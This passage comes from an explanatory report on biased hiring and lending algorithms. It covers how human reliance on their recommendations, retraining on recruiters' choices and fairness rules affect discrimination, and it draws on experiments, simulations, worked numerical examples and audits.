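The result holds when the recruiter overestimates a real gap. If the recruiter starts out believing there is no gap (*d* = 0), the same group-specific advice creates a gap of 1.7. The result also assumes that the data are unbiased. If managers have underrated Group B in the past, group-specific advice would lead the recruiter to accept their prejudice as fact. Finally, the recruiter's bias has to come from a mistaken belief rather than from dislike, which better information does not correct.

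### A test with mathematics scores

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment. The 1,241 participants made 14,248 guesses about how well other people had done on a mathematics test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, sex and education, along with an average score for other test-takers, and earned more for accurate guesses. Depending on the condition, the average covered all test-takers, those of a similar age, or those of a similar age and education. In half of the conditions, it was further limited to test-takers of the same sex.

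Women had scored slightly higher than men. Participants guessed that men had done better when the average combined both sexes, but their guesses for men and women did not clearly differ when the average was specific to each sex. This fits the prediction, because information about sex reduced a gap that remained with the combined average.

But the result depends on how the guesses are weighted. The figures above weight each type of test-taker by its share of the original group, in which fewer women than men had a four-year college degree. In a comparison of equal numbers of men and women with similar ages and education, participants who saw the neutral average rated the two sexes about equally. Those who saw the sex-specific average guessed even higher for women, which was closer to the truth but made the gap between men and women larger.

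Participants therefore do not seem to have believed that a woman would do worse than a similar man. They misjudged how education relates to mathematics scores for each sex, which differs from the false belief in the mathematical model. The researchers also describe their results as preliminary. The experiment supports the broader claim that advice can affect human decisions differently from automatic ones, but it is weaker evidence for the exact mechanism.

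The law may also prevent an employer from using the remedy. Giving a recruiter separate expectations for women and men is likely to count as disparate treatment under US employment law. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that the law may forbid using a protected characteristic. They add that removing its close proxies, like removing the characteristic itself, can make the advice less informative about the true difference between groups.

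### Fair and ordinary advice for professionals

Most participants in these experiments had no professional experience of hiring. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran a larger test with people who did. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023, half from HR and half from banking.

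The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. For the hiring task, applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending task, they received money and decided how much to pay back.
2. The researchers trained models to predict which applicants would do well. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.
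3. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to see advice from the fair model, and 477 to see advice from the generic one.

HR professionals earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums. For each applicant, they saw an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic. The researchers also told them whether the tool took gender and nationality into account, and warned users of the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

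The generic models strongly favored men and slightly favored Germans. Professionals who decided alone favored women and Germans. Those who used the fair tool no longer favored women, while those who used the generic tool favored men and also put Italian applicants at a disadvantage. Correcting the tool therefore prevented discrimination against women that the generic tool would have caused, but it did not reduce the professionals' bias by nationality.

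The warning made no clear difference, since professionals were as likely to follow the generic tool as the fair one. Even when the tool graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The tool's support raised an applicant's chance of being chosen from 45% to 55%, which implies a reliance of about 0.1, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 in the American experiment with racially biased recommendations. The American participants had to choose quickly between nearly identical candidates, whereas the European professionals could see clear differences and had just listed their own preferences. Most of the European professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the tool.

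Before choosing, the professionals had stated what kind of applicant they favored, and on average Germans favored Germans and Italians favored Italians. These preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they used the fair tool, the generic tool or no tool. Gaudeul and colleagues found no evidence for their concern that people might use a fair score as a baseline and discriminate more precisely on top of it.

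The mathematical model would predict the nationality result, because a tool that ignores nationality gives people no reason to change their beliefs about it. The gender result fits the model less well, since advice that ignored gender reduced the gender gap. The grades may have drawn attention to other characteristics, but the experiment did not test why the two results differed.

The experiment also used a narrow definition of "fair". The researchers first tried methods that correct for gender and nationality together, but the results were unsatisfactory, so they removed both characteristics instead. The fair model could still use income and education, which may be proxies for gender. The experiment measured performance by having people solve sums for five minutes, which is much simpler than doing a job.

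In a longer report on the same project, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) conclude that human and algorithmic biases can "intersect rather than cancel each other out". They also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who said they would generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. If this holds beyond such a small sample, a manager's instructions could matter as much as the tool or the recruiter's private beliefs.

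### How much of the gap can a better model remove?

All of these experiments end with a choice on a screen, so none of them measured the effect of a fairer recommendation on actual hires. They do help explain why correcting a model sometimes removes most of the bias and sometimes removes little. As a rough approximation,

gap in decisions = decision-maker's own gap + reliance × gap in recommendations.

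Suppose recruiters would favor men by 6 percentage points without a tool, and the tool favors men by 20. If reliance is 0.5, the gap in decisions is 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 16 points. A perfectly corrected tool reduces the gap to 6 points, a drop of about 60%. If reliance is only 0.1, the gap is 8 points, and the same correction removes a quarter of it. Correcting a model helps most where people follow it closely, which is also where a biased model does the most harm.

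If the decision-makers have no bias of their own, correcting the tool can remove the whole gap. In the American experiment, participants who saw neutral recommendations showed no clear racial preference. The balanced slates for plumbers and software engineers gave similar results. How much of the gap remains after debiasing the model therefore depends on who makes the decision and for which job.

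The approximation fails when people follow a tool selectively. For paralegals, for example, it would have predicted a larger gender gap among people who used the neural network than among people working alone, but the gap was smaller.

An employer could try to cancel the remaining gap by making the tool favor women. With a reliance of 0.5 and an average human gap of 6 points in favor of men, a tool that favors women by 12 points would bring the average gap to zero. But a recruiter who had no bias would then favor women by 6 points, and one who had favored men by 12 points would still favor men by 6. The employer's overall figures for men and women would look equal, but each candidate's treatment would still depend on which recruiter opened the application.

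## Does a debiased model stay debiased after retraining?

Each experiment with corrected recommendations stopped after one round of choices. In regular use, an employer may retrain the model on its recruiters' choices. If the recruiters still favor one group, the retrained model can relearn the preference that the employer had removed from the earlier version.

### How a corrected model drifts back

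An illustration with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose equally qualified men and women apply for the same job. The *gap* is the percentage of men whom recruiters contact minus the percentage of women. Let *m* be the gap if the employer carried out the model's recommendations automatically, *h* the gap if recruiters decided without the model, and *w* their reliance on it. The gap in the assisted decisions is then

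*wm* + (1 − *w*)*h*.

This is a weighted average, so the recruiters' own preferences count for less the more they rely on the model.

Suppose *w* is 0.8, *h* is 10 points, and the employer has just corrected the model, so *m* is 0. The gap in decisions is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. The employer then retrains the model to predict whom recruiters contact, and the new model reproduces the 2-point gap. In the next round the gap in decisions is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points.

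| Round | Model's gap without further correction | Gap in decisions without further correction | Gap in decisions if the employer corrects the model at every retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 2 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 2 |
| **Long run** | **10** | **10** | **2** |

If the model starts with no gap, the gap in decisions after *t* rounds is *h*(1 − *w*ᵗ). Wherever the model starts, the gap in decisions approaches the recruiters' own gap of 10 points. A model that started with a 30-point gap would lead to gaps of 26, 22.8 and 20.2 points in the first three rounds, falling toward 10. If the recruiters had no preference, retraining on their choices would slowly remove the model's bias.

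A one-time correction lasts only if recruiters copy the model completely. Otherwise the gap returns, and recruiters' reliance on the model affects how fast it returns but not its final size. With a reliance of 0.2, the gap in decisions is already 8 points in the first round.

The weighted average may underestimate the gap. The approximation used earlier for single decisions added the recruiters' own gap in full, giving *h* + *wm*. With the same numbers, retraining would then produce gaps of 10, 18 and 24.4 points, rising toward *h*/(1 − *w*) = 50. The weighted average fits if the tool displaces the recruiters' preferences, and the sum fits if it leaves them intact. The European experiment with HR and banking professionals gives evidence for both, since the fair tool removed their preference for women but not their bias by nationality.

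Employers can slow the drift by keeping older data. If half the records at every retraining come from a fixed, corrected set, the model's gap settles at 1.7 points and the gap in decisions at 3.3.

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, 2024) analyzes a more general version of this process. A model's recommendations change people's decisions, and the next model is trained on those decisions, which only approximate the right answers. The process can settle at different *stable points*, where the assisted decisions perform no better or worse than the model alone. At some of these points, the decisions are worse than the best possible ones. In the illustration, the stable point is the 10-point gap.

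Sühr also tested people on a task with known right answers. They would have gained more from the model if they had followed its recommendations rationally. Paying them for better decisions had no detectable benefit. The study measured the quality of the answers, not discrimination.

An employer that retrains a model and tracks only its accuracy can miss growing bias. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examines a procedure in which each round of retraining adds some examples that people have labeled and others that the current model has labeled. Retraining made the classifiers more accurate but also more biased.

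### Could the model compensate for the recruiters?

The employer could try to offset the recruiters' preference with the tilt toward women described earlier. With the weighted average, the gap in decisions is zero when

*m* = −(1 − *w*)*h*/*w*.

In the illustration this is −0.2 × 10 / 0.8 = −2.5, so a model that favors women by 2.5 points leads to equal decisions. Changing the model alone closes the gap here, which is a serious objection to the claim that changing a model can't be enough. But the employer would have to repeat the adjustment each time it retrains. If it retrains on the equal decisions without adjusting the model again, the new model has no gap and the next decisions again favor men by 2 points.

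The employer can find the right tilt without asking recruiters about their prejudices. It randomly assigns them different versions of the model and measures their reliance by how far their decisions move. It then divides the gap that remains under a neutral model by that reliance, which here gives 2 / 0.8 = 2.5. But the calculation requires comparing equally qualified men and women, and employers often can't tell who is equally qualified.

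The tilt must also change as behavior changes. The table shows what happens if the model continues to favor women by 2.5 points. Negative numbers mean the decisions favor women.

| Situation | Reliance | Recruiters' own gap | Gap in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the employer estimated | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Recruiters rely on the model less | 0.6 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Recruiters rely on the model more | 0.9 | 10 | −1.25 |
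| Recruiters are less biased than the employer thought | 0.8 | 5 | −1 |
| Recruiters notice the tilt and resent it | 0.6 | 15 | 4.5 |

With less reliance, the tilt is less effective but still helps, because a neutral model would leave a 4-point gap in that case. Backlash is worse, because it leaves the 4.5-point gap in the last row, more than twice the gap the employer was trying to remove.

There is little evidence about how likely backlash is. In the American experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants followed recommendations that favored non-white candidates about as closely as those that favored white candidates. But each participant made only a few choices, and recruiters who use a tool for months have more time to notice a pattern and discuss it.

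Compensation is also impractical if people mostly ignore the model. With a reliance of 0.1, about the level among the European professionals, the model would have to favor women by 90 points to offset a 10-point human gap. Even a small adjustment based on an applicant's sex is likely to count as disparate treatment in the United States.

### If the label is job performance

The model in the illustration drifts because it is retrained on the recruiters' choices. Suppose the employer instead trains it on an accurate measure of job performance. The employer hires fewer women than men, but the women it hires perform as well as the men, so the retrained model still has no gap. The gap in decisions stays at 2 points instead of growing to 10.

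This better result depends on how recruiters discriminate and who measures performance. If recruiters hold women to a higher standard in interviews, Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal could make the retrained model favor women, unintentionally offsetting some of the recruiters' bias. Performance ratings biased against women would have the opposite effect.

Recruiters can also make accurate labels scarce. Suppose 70% of the applicants in each group would do well, and the model recommends applicants from a group only if more than half of that group's recorded hires did well. If the records include 100 women, their success rate will almost never be 50% or lower by chance. If recruiters override most recommendations of women and hire only ten, there is a 15% chance that five or fewer do well. In that case, the model would stop recommending women even though every label is correct.

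### Lending simulations, with and without overrides

A research group in Frankfurt has studied retraining with data that show what would have happened to the people a model rejected. An early paper from the project, *The Terminator of Social Welfare?* by Bauer, Pfeuffer and colleagues, used a trust game as a stand-in for lending and similar exchanges. Two players each start with 10 units of money. The first decides whether to send the 10 units to the second, who then decides whether to send 10 units back. The researchers double any amount sent. Sending money first is like granting a loan, and sending money back is like repaying it.

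First-year economics students at a German university played the game between 2016 and 2019. Each student said in advance how they would respond, as second player, to either move by the first player. The researchers therefore knew how everyone would have responded to trust, including people the model later refused. Data with selective labels normally lack this information. Cleaning the data left 1,051 usable records.

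The researchers trained models to predict from 16 characteristics, including personality traits and gender, whether a person would return the favor. About 75% of the women and 69% of the men in the data did so. To create a biased model, the researchers removed all the women who had returned the favor from the training data. The resulting model estimated women's average chance of returning the favor at 3%. It classified as trustworthy only 1.5% of the women who would have returned the favor, compared with 60% of the men who would have.

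The usual check would not have revealed the problem, because about 71% of the people the model selected to be trusted returned the favor, almost the same as for an unbiased model. But the most biased model selected only 30% of all the people who would have returned the favor, compared with 69% for the unbiased model.

The researchers then retrained the models over many rounds, after each round adding to the training data the responses of people the model had trusted, but not of those it had refused. The table shows the average squared error of the predictions, where 0 is perfect and 1 means the model was certain and wrong every time.

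| Initial training data | Error for women at the start | Error for men at the start | Error for women after retraining | Error for men after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the women were trustworthy | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| None of the women were trustworthy | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

For the most biased model, the overall error fell from 0.52 to 0.26 after 25 rounds and to 0.10 after 50. The error fell because the model based its estimates on many characteristics, so it still trusted about 1% of women at first. Their responses raised its estimates for similar women, so it trusted more of them and the correction sped up. In the earlier career-break example, everyone in the disadvantaged group had the same low score, so nobody tested the low estimate and it persisted.

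The simulation probably exaggerates how well retraining works. The same 256 people kept reappearing in the data, so later versions of the model could partly memorize them. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they wanted to see whether self-correction was possible at all. They also assumed that nobody overrode the model.

*Feedback Loops in Machine Learning* (Bauer, Heigl and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same project, used existing empirical data to simulate a sequence of decisions, such as loan approvals, in which people could override the model's predictions. Continuously updating the model again tended to reduce discrimination and improve economic results. However, the human decision-makers sometimes hindered this correction, and could even make an initially unbiased model discriminatory over time.

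The project's summary, SAFE's *Algorithmic Discrimination*, states that retraining corrects a biased model "only if the human in the loop does not perpetuate discriminatory behaviors". SAFE, the financial research institute that hosted the project, therefore recommends combining regular updates with safeguards against human discrimination.

These results agree with the illustration that retraining can remove a bias or bring it back, depending on what people do between updates. They are stronger evidence that overrides can bring bias back than that overrides commonly do, because the override results come from simulations and a trust game among students differs from a recruiter's work.

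### Fair selection that causes harm later

A fairness rule can also have unwanted effects when the model and the recruiters both follow it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied what a lender's choices do to borrowers' credit scores. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default. If *ρ* is the chance of repayment, the expected change for someone who gets a loan is

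*c*₊*ρ* + *c*₋(1 − *ρ*),

where *c*₊ is the gain from repaying and *c*₋ is the loss from defaulting, written as a negative number. The *delayed impact* on a group is the sum of these changes divided by the number of people in the group, including those who get no loan.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that repayment raises a borrower's score by 50 points and default lowers it by 100. The lender earns 1 unit from repayment and loses 4 from default. A loan then raises the borrower's score on average if the chance of repayment is above 67%, but it is profitable for the lender only above 80%.

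Group A has 100 members, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. Group B has 900 members, of whom 720 have a 90% chance and 180 have a 50% chance. The table shows the effect on Group A if the lender maximizes profit under different rules.

| Lender's rule | Loans to Group A | Average change in Group A's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit, with no fairness rule | 20 | +7 |
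| Maximize profit with equal selection rates | 80 | −2 |
| Maximize profit with equal opportunity | about 85 | −3.2 |
| Choose what is best for Group A's scores | 40 | +8 |

Under both fairness rules, the lender gives loans to at least 40 people in Group A who have only a 50% chance of repaying, which is too low for a loan to help them on average. The lender accepts the losses because Group A is small, and cutting lending in Group B to match would cost more.

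Other numbers would give a different result. Liu and colleagues prove that equal selection rates and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that either rule can be better than the other. Unconstrained profit maximization never lowers the average in their model, because they assume that any loan profitable to the lender also helps the average borrower.

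They also show that the fairness rules are more likely to help if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group. This matters for debiasing because people usually correct a hiring model when it underrates capable candidates. If 40 of the 60 people who appeared to have a 50% chance actually had a 90% chance, giving 80 loans to Group A would raise its scores. The warning applies most when a rule adds people who are less likely to succeed, and least when it corrects a false estimate.

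The comparison with hiring is also imperfect because the model assumes that rejection has no average effect on a person's score. Someone who can't get a job may lose skills or have a growing gap on their CV, so being hired could be better than rejection even with only a moderate chance of succeeding. Liu and colleagues note that their formula can include such effects. They also study only one round, with no retraining.

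### A temporary rule with a lasting effect

The drift in the first illustration depends on the assumption that the recruiters never change. A temporary correction could have a lasting effect if it changed what employers believe about a group or how applicants invest in their skills.

In *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2017) built a mathematical model with two labor markets. In the temporary market, firms must hire from each group at equal rates. In the permanent market, they judge each worker individually, with no group rule. Workers' individual reputations affect their group's reputation, which affects how employers treat its other members.

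Without the rule, the two groups can remain unequal indefinitely, even though another outcome would make some people better off and nobody worse off. The rule, which need not be permanent, gives members of the disadvantaged group a chance to build good reputations and raises the reputation of the whole group. A later version of the paper, *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2017), argues that isolated checks on a hiring procedure have a limited ability to create lasting fairness, because past discrimination has already shaped workers' opportunities and incentives.

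Suppose that in the first illustration, the recruiters' own gap also moves a tenth of the way toward the gap in their assisted decisions after each round. If the employer corrects the model once and then lets it retrain freely, the gap eventually settles at about 7 points instead of 10. If the employer holds the model's gap at zero for 20 rounds before letting it retrain freely, the gap settles at about 1.5 points. The improvement lasts because the recruiters became less biased while using a neutral tool.

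It is uncertain whether recruiters would learn this way. In the moving-dot experiment, people became more accurate after working with an accurate algorithm, but nobody has shown that months of neutral recommendations reduce a recruiter's prejudice. Hu and Chen's result also depends on workers responding to better opportunities, but Coate and Loury showed that equal hiring rates can weaken workers' incentives. The case for a temporary rule is therefore mainly theoretical.

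### Keeping a model fair when rejected applicants have no outcome

Newer research tries to account for a model's later effects during training. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of this work, explains that fairness must be maintained continuously rather than corrected once, because the population changes. Some methods train a model on past data, then estimate its later effects from new outcomes and use that estimate to adjust the model.

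*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents ELF, an algorithm designed to limit long-term harm. The user sets the maximum acceptable probability of ELF returning a model that fails the chosen fairness test. With enough data and under certain assumptions, ELF finds a fair model if one exists. The guarantee applies to the chosen measure of later impact, so an employer would first need reliable data on what happens to applicants.

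Most methods for long-term fairness assume that the decision-maker eventually learns everyone's outcome. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows why this assumption can hide discrimination. If an employer checks for equal opportunity using only the people it accepted, it will find that it accepted 100% of capable men and 100% of capable women, however many capable women it turned away.

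An employer could use a second model to predict how the rejected applicants would have performed, but errors in those predictions can also distort the result. If *r* is a group's rejection rate and *ε* is the average error in the predictions for its rejected members, then

estimated gap in qualifications = true gap + *r*₁*ε*₁ − *r*₀*ε*₀,

where the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the two groups. Suppose men and women are equally qualified, but the employer rejects 80% of the women and 50% of the men. If the second model underestimates the rejected women by 10 percentage points and is correct about the men, women will seem 8 points less qualified.

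Valdrighi and colleagues developed SELLF, a method that reduces these errors by accepting some applicants it is uncertain about. They tested it in a simulated lending market where scores rose after repayment and fell after default. The table shows the average gap between groups in the share of creditworthy people who got loans. Each lender started with resources of 1,000.

| Method | Average gap | Lender's average resources |
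|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Existing fairness methods, using accepted applicants' outcomes | 0.30 to 0.41 | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| Fairness method that could see everyone's outcome | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF, using accepted applicants' outcomes | 0.03 | 1,246 |

The existing fairness methods did little better than profit maximization because they could not detect the gap. SELLF nearly eliminated it, but the lender's average gain was about 60% smaller than under profit maximization. In a simulation of school admissions, which used a different measure of fairness, SELLF reduced the gap only from 0.15 to 0.12, against a target of 0.05.

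How much a decision-maker gives up for fairness may depend on how long it is willing to wait. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) defines the price of fairness as the share of possible gain that a decision-maker gives up to satisfy a fairness rule. The paper's rule requires two groups to have similar average scores after the decisions. In the worst case, a decision-maker that meets this rule in a single round can lose almost the entire possible gain, even if the groups were nearly identical at the start.

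Over many rounds, the price can be low if the decision-maker invests in people who are likely to improve but are not yet profitable. In the lending example, these are the 20 people in Group A with a 70% chance of repaying. In hiring, they might be candidates who need training before they become productive. An employer would have less reason to train them if it expected them to leave soon afterward.

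In these models, the decision-maker carries out the chosen policy. A recruiter who can override it may reject the unfamiliar candidates whom a method such as SELLF selects to learn about them. Valdrighi and colleagues assume that anyone the current policy might reject had some chance of acceptance under an earlier one. If recruiters always turn down a certain kind of applicant, that assumption fails, and retraining can't supply the missing outcomes for those applicants.

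## What reduces discrimination when people keep the final say?

In the retraining example, the recruiters' own preference for men brought the gap back into a corrected model. An employer that leaves the final say with recruiters can try to weaken that preference, keep it out of the training data, or measure it well enough to notice when it returns. Most tests of these approaches cover one session or one round of hiring, so they can't show whether an effect lasts.

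| Measure | What it acts on | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding names and photos | The decision | A simulated labor market, and 27 months of use at Jobindex without a comparison group |
| Scoring answers against fixed criteria | The decision | One hiring round |
| Judging before seeing the advice | The decision | One session, with faces instead of candidates |
| More time per candidate | The decision | Indirect evidence only |
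| Implicit association tests and warnings | Awareness | One session each |
| Better labels | The data | Mathematical models and simulations |
| Recording overrides | The data | Indirect evidence from past hiring |
| Interviewing people the model ranks low | The data | Repeated retraining, but on old records |
| Auditing each stage | Measurement | Five years of records from one agency |
| Limiting overrides | The decision | Past hiring at 15 firms, without randomization |
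| AI interviews | What recruiters know | One hiring round per experiment |

### How recruiters reach a decision

Hiding names and photos stops recruiters from acting on them, but it is hard to tell how much discrimination this prevents. Recruiters at Jobindex saw neither and reproduced only part of the recommender's bias, but there was no comparable group of recruiters who could see the names.

Hiding them may also change who applies. In an online experiment by Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026), some participants acted as recruiters and others could apply for a technical coding task. One version of the résumé showed gender, age and a rough signal of skills, and the other hid gender and age. People who did not fit the stereotype for the task were more likely to apply when gender and age were hidden. That could weaken the sampling loop, in which members of a group expect rejection and stop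 applying.

The benefit may disappear after a rejection. Candidates may not apply again if they suspect bias. If they fail a blind process, they can't blame bias but may conclude that their skills are too weak. Boring and colleagues also studied how people respond to such feedback, but only in their simulated market.

With structured criteria, every candidate answers the same questions and is scored on the same scale. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) cites a long line of research in which structured assessments predicted job performance better than résumés or unstructured interviews. But assessors using the same scale can still favor different groups.

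For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States. Four professional evaluators and a widely used commercial AI tool scored recorded interviews with 1,019 applicants against the same criteria. On average, the AI tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men. The evaluators scored men 0.11 standard deviations higher than women, but that gap was not quite statistically significant. Men made up 48% of the applicants in the top quarter of the AI tool's scores and 63% of those in the top quarter of the evaluators' scores. Applicants from underrepresented racial groups, mostly Black and Hispanic, made up 37% of the AI tool's top quarter and 30% of the evaluators'.

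The comparison does not isolate the effect of using AI. The tool read only transcripts, while the evaluators watched or listened to the recordings, so hiding applicants' faces and voices may explain part of the difference. An employer could test this by giving its evaluators only transcripts.

The evaluators also seem to have let the first answer influence the rest. Their scores for the first question correlated above 0.80 with their scores for each later question, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI tool. This may be because good candidates answer every question well, but the evaluators' later scores added almost nothing to predictions of who would find a job. Scoring every candidate's first answer before scoring any second answers might reduce this influence, though Avery and colleagues did not try it.

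Recruiters could also record their own judgment before they see the algorithm's recommendation. This makes it harder to simply copy the recommendation, and the employer can measure how much recruiters rely on it by comparing their first and final choices.

In the face experiment by Glickman and Sharot, participants gave their own answer before seeing the network's. They still often switched to the network's answer, and their first answers drifted toward its bias. Judging first may therefore protect an individual decision without preventing recruiters from learning a bias. It can also backfire if the tool is fairer than the recruiters, because they may keep their first choice.

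The evidence on time to deliberate is weaker still. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone four minutes per vacancy, so their experiment can't show whether more time would have reduced copying. In the study by Avery and colleagues, scores that evaluators gave later in the day were less predictive of who would find a job, which suggests that fatigue matters. Workload may matter too. In one of the experiments by Aka and colleagues, recruiters with thousands of applications could shortlist anyone but considered only people who had completed an AI interview. More time helps only if recruiters use it to consider people the tool hasn't favored.

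### Making recruiters aware of bias

Some workplace training on unconscious bias includes an implicit association test. Wilson and colleagues randomly assigned participants to take a five-minute version before or after they chose candidates. Participants who took it first chose candidates who did not fit the common stereotype about race and job status 13% more often.

That figure combines different changes. For high-status jobs, participants who took the test first favored Black candidates 13.0% more and Hispanic candidates 12.7% more. When the choice was between white and Asian candidates, the change came from low-status jobs, where participants favored Asian candidates 12.6% less. So choosing against a stereotype can mean selecting fewer people from a minority group.

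The result is also statistically fragile. The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between high- and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. There was no clear sign that the test made participants follow biased recommendations less closely. The test seems to have changed their choices depending on the type of job, regardless of what the tool recommended. Participants finished the experiment in about 25 minutes, so it can't show whether training affects hiring months later.

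Warnings have not worked much better. Neither the warning about discrimination in the European experiment with professionals nor the general warning in the tissue experiment had a clear effect. Awareness measures are cheap, but an employer shouldn't rely on them without checking whether they change decisions.

### Keeping biased decisions out of the data

An employer can weaken the loop without changing recruiters' minds by no longer using their choices as training labels. The experiments by Aka and colleagues suggest using a hiring manager's verdict instead. A hiring manager interviewed the finalists without seeing the AI's assessment or knowing which recruiters had used it. Because the manager could not simply repeat the AI's recommendation, the manager's verdict would make a better label than the recruiters' shortlist, though it could still reflect the manager's own bias.

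Inconsistent recruiters can supply better training data than consistent ones. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show that an algorithm can remove human bias from historical data only if the human decisions were inconsistent enough. Otherwise, the algorithm repeats the bias or makes it worse.

Suppose recruiters usually reject graduates of a little-known college, but interview 20 of them largely by chance. If eight turn out to be good candidates, a model trained on those outcomes can learn that the college's graduates are worth considering. If the recruiters had rejected every graduate, the model would have no outcomes from that college to learn from.

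This noise helps because it affects who gets a chance, but noise in the label can make bias worse, as it did in the face experiment.

An employer can test the model's low rankings without waiting for recruiters to be inconsistent. If it holds 100 interviews a month, it could reserve five for low-ranked applicants chosen at random, which would give it 60 outcomes after a year. If 18 of those applicants did well, the true success rate for low-ranked applicants would probably be between 18% and 42%. That would be enough to show that a predicted rate of 5% is wrong, but 60 outcomes would be too few to compare men and women reliably. The exploration algorithm that Li and colleagues tested chooses such applicants more selectively.

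Overrides can be useful evidence if the employer records what the tool recommended, what the recruiter did and why, whether the candidate received an offer, and how well the hire did. The employer could then check whether people hired against the tool's advice did well. It would learn nothing about recommended candidates whom recruiters rejected, unless it also interviewed some of them.

### Auditing each stage

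Selection rates at each stage can show where a gap appears. In this invented example, the men and women who apply are equally qualified.

| Stage | Men | Women | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Recommended by the tool | 400 | 380 | 0.95 |
| Invited by a recruiter | 100 | 66 | 0.69 |
| Offered a job by a manager | 20 | 13 | 0.98 |
| **Whole process** | **20 of 1,000** | **13 of 1,000** | **0.65** |

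The stage ratios show that nearly all of the gap appears when recruiters choose whom to invite. Auditors who examined only the tool would find little wrong, and if they examined only job offers, they would find a large gap but not the stage where it arises.

The tool could still be the cause. If it recommends women almost as often as men but puts them lower on the list, a recruiter who works from the top will invite fewer women. The employer can test this by shuffling the list for a random half of its recruiters. If the gap disappears among those recruiters, the ranking caused it, and if it remains, the recruiters' own choices are a more likely cause.

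An auditor can also test the ranking separately. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes using language models to generate synthetic résumés in which qualifications and demographic signals vary independently. Software then ranks the résumés and tests for differences between groups. This avoids the problem of unequal qualifications but doesn't measure bias in recruiters' decisions, which would need a similar test.

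In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited a real seven-stage process at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which matches job seekers with employers. Analysts there search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, review the results and send employers a shortlist. The records cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlist results were less reassuring.

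| Type of job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.44% | 9.53% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 9.45% | 7.43% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 8.12% | 6.74% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 11.74% | 12.12% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 11.87% | 9.00% | 0.76 |

In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. Matched women were therefore shortlisted at less than half the rate of matched men. The gap arose when analysts reviewed the matched candidates by hand, but the order in which the platform listed them may have contributed.

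Galdón-Clavell could not separate these causes because the analysts did not record their search terms, their reasons for excluding people or the filters they used, which could include sex and age. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, so some of the gaps may reflect differences in qualifications.

Even ratios for every hiring stage can miss people who never enter the process. Barcelona's records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The cause could be exclusion, a failure to reach older people or a fault in the dataset.

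The gender gap in shortlisting fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although the agency documented no deliberate correction. Shortlisting rates for both sexes also fell by about half, which alone could have reduced the gap to roughly 3.3 points. The rest of the fall has no clear explanation. Galdón-Clavell reasonably concludes that employers should monitor their systems continuously, though her organization, Eticas, carries out such audits.

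### The case for less discretion

If recruiters add bias, an employer could give them less freedom to override the tool. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), the best-known evidence for this, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-center work. The firms introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers did not have to follow it. People hired after the test was in place stayed longer than those hired without it.

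The researchers then compared 445 managers who had chosen from about 400,000 applicants. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower color rating on the test while an applicant with a higher one was not hired. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar test scores. These hires also did not produce more per hour at the firms that measured output. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

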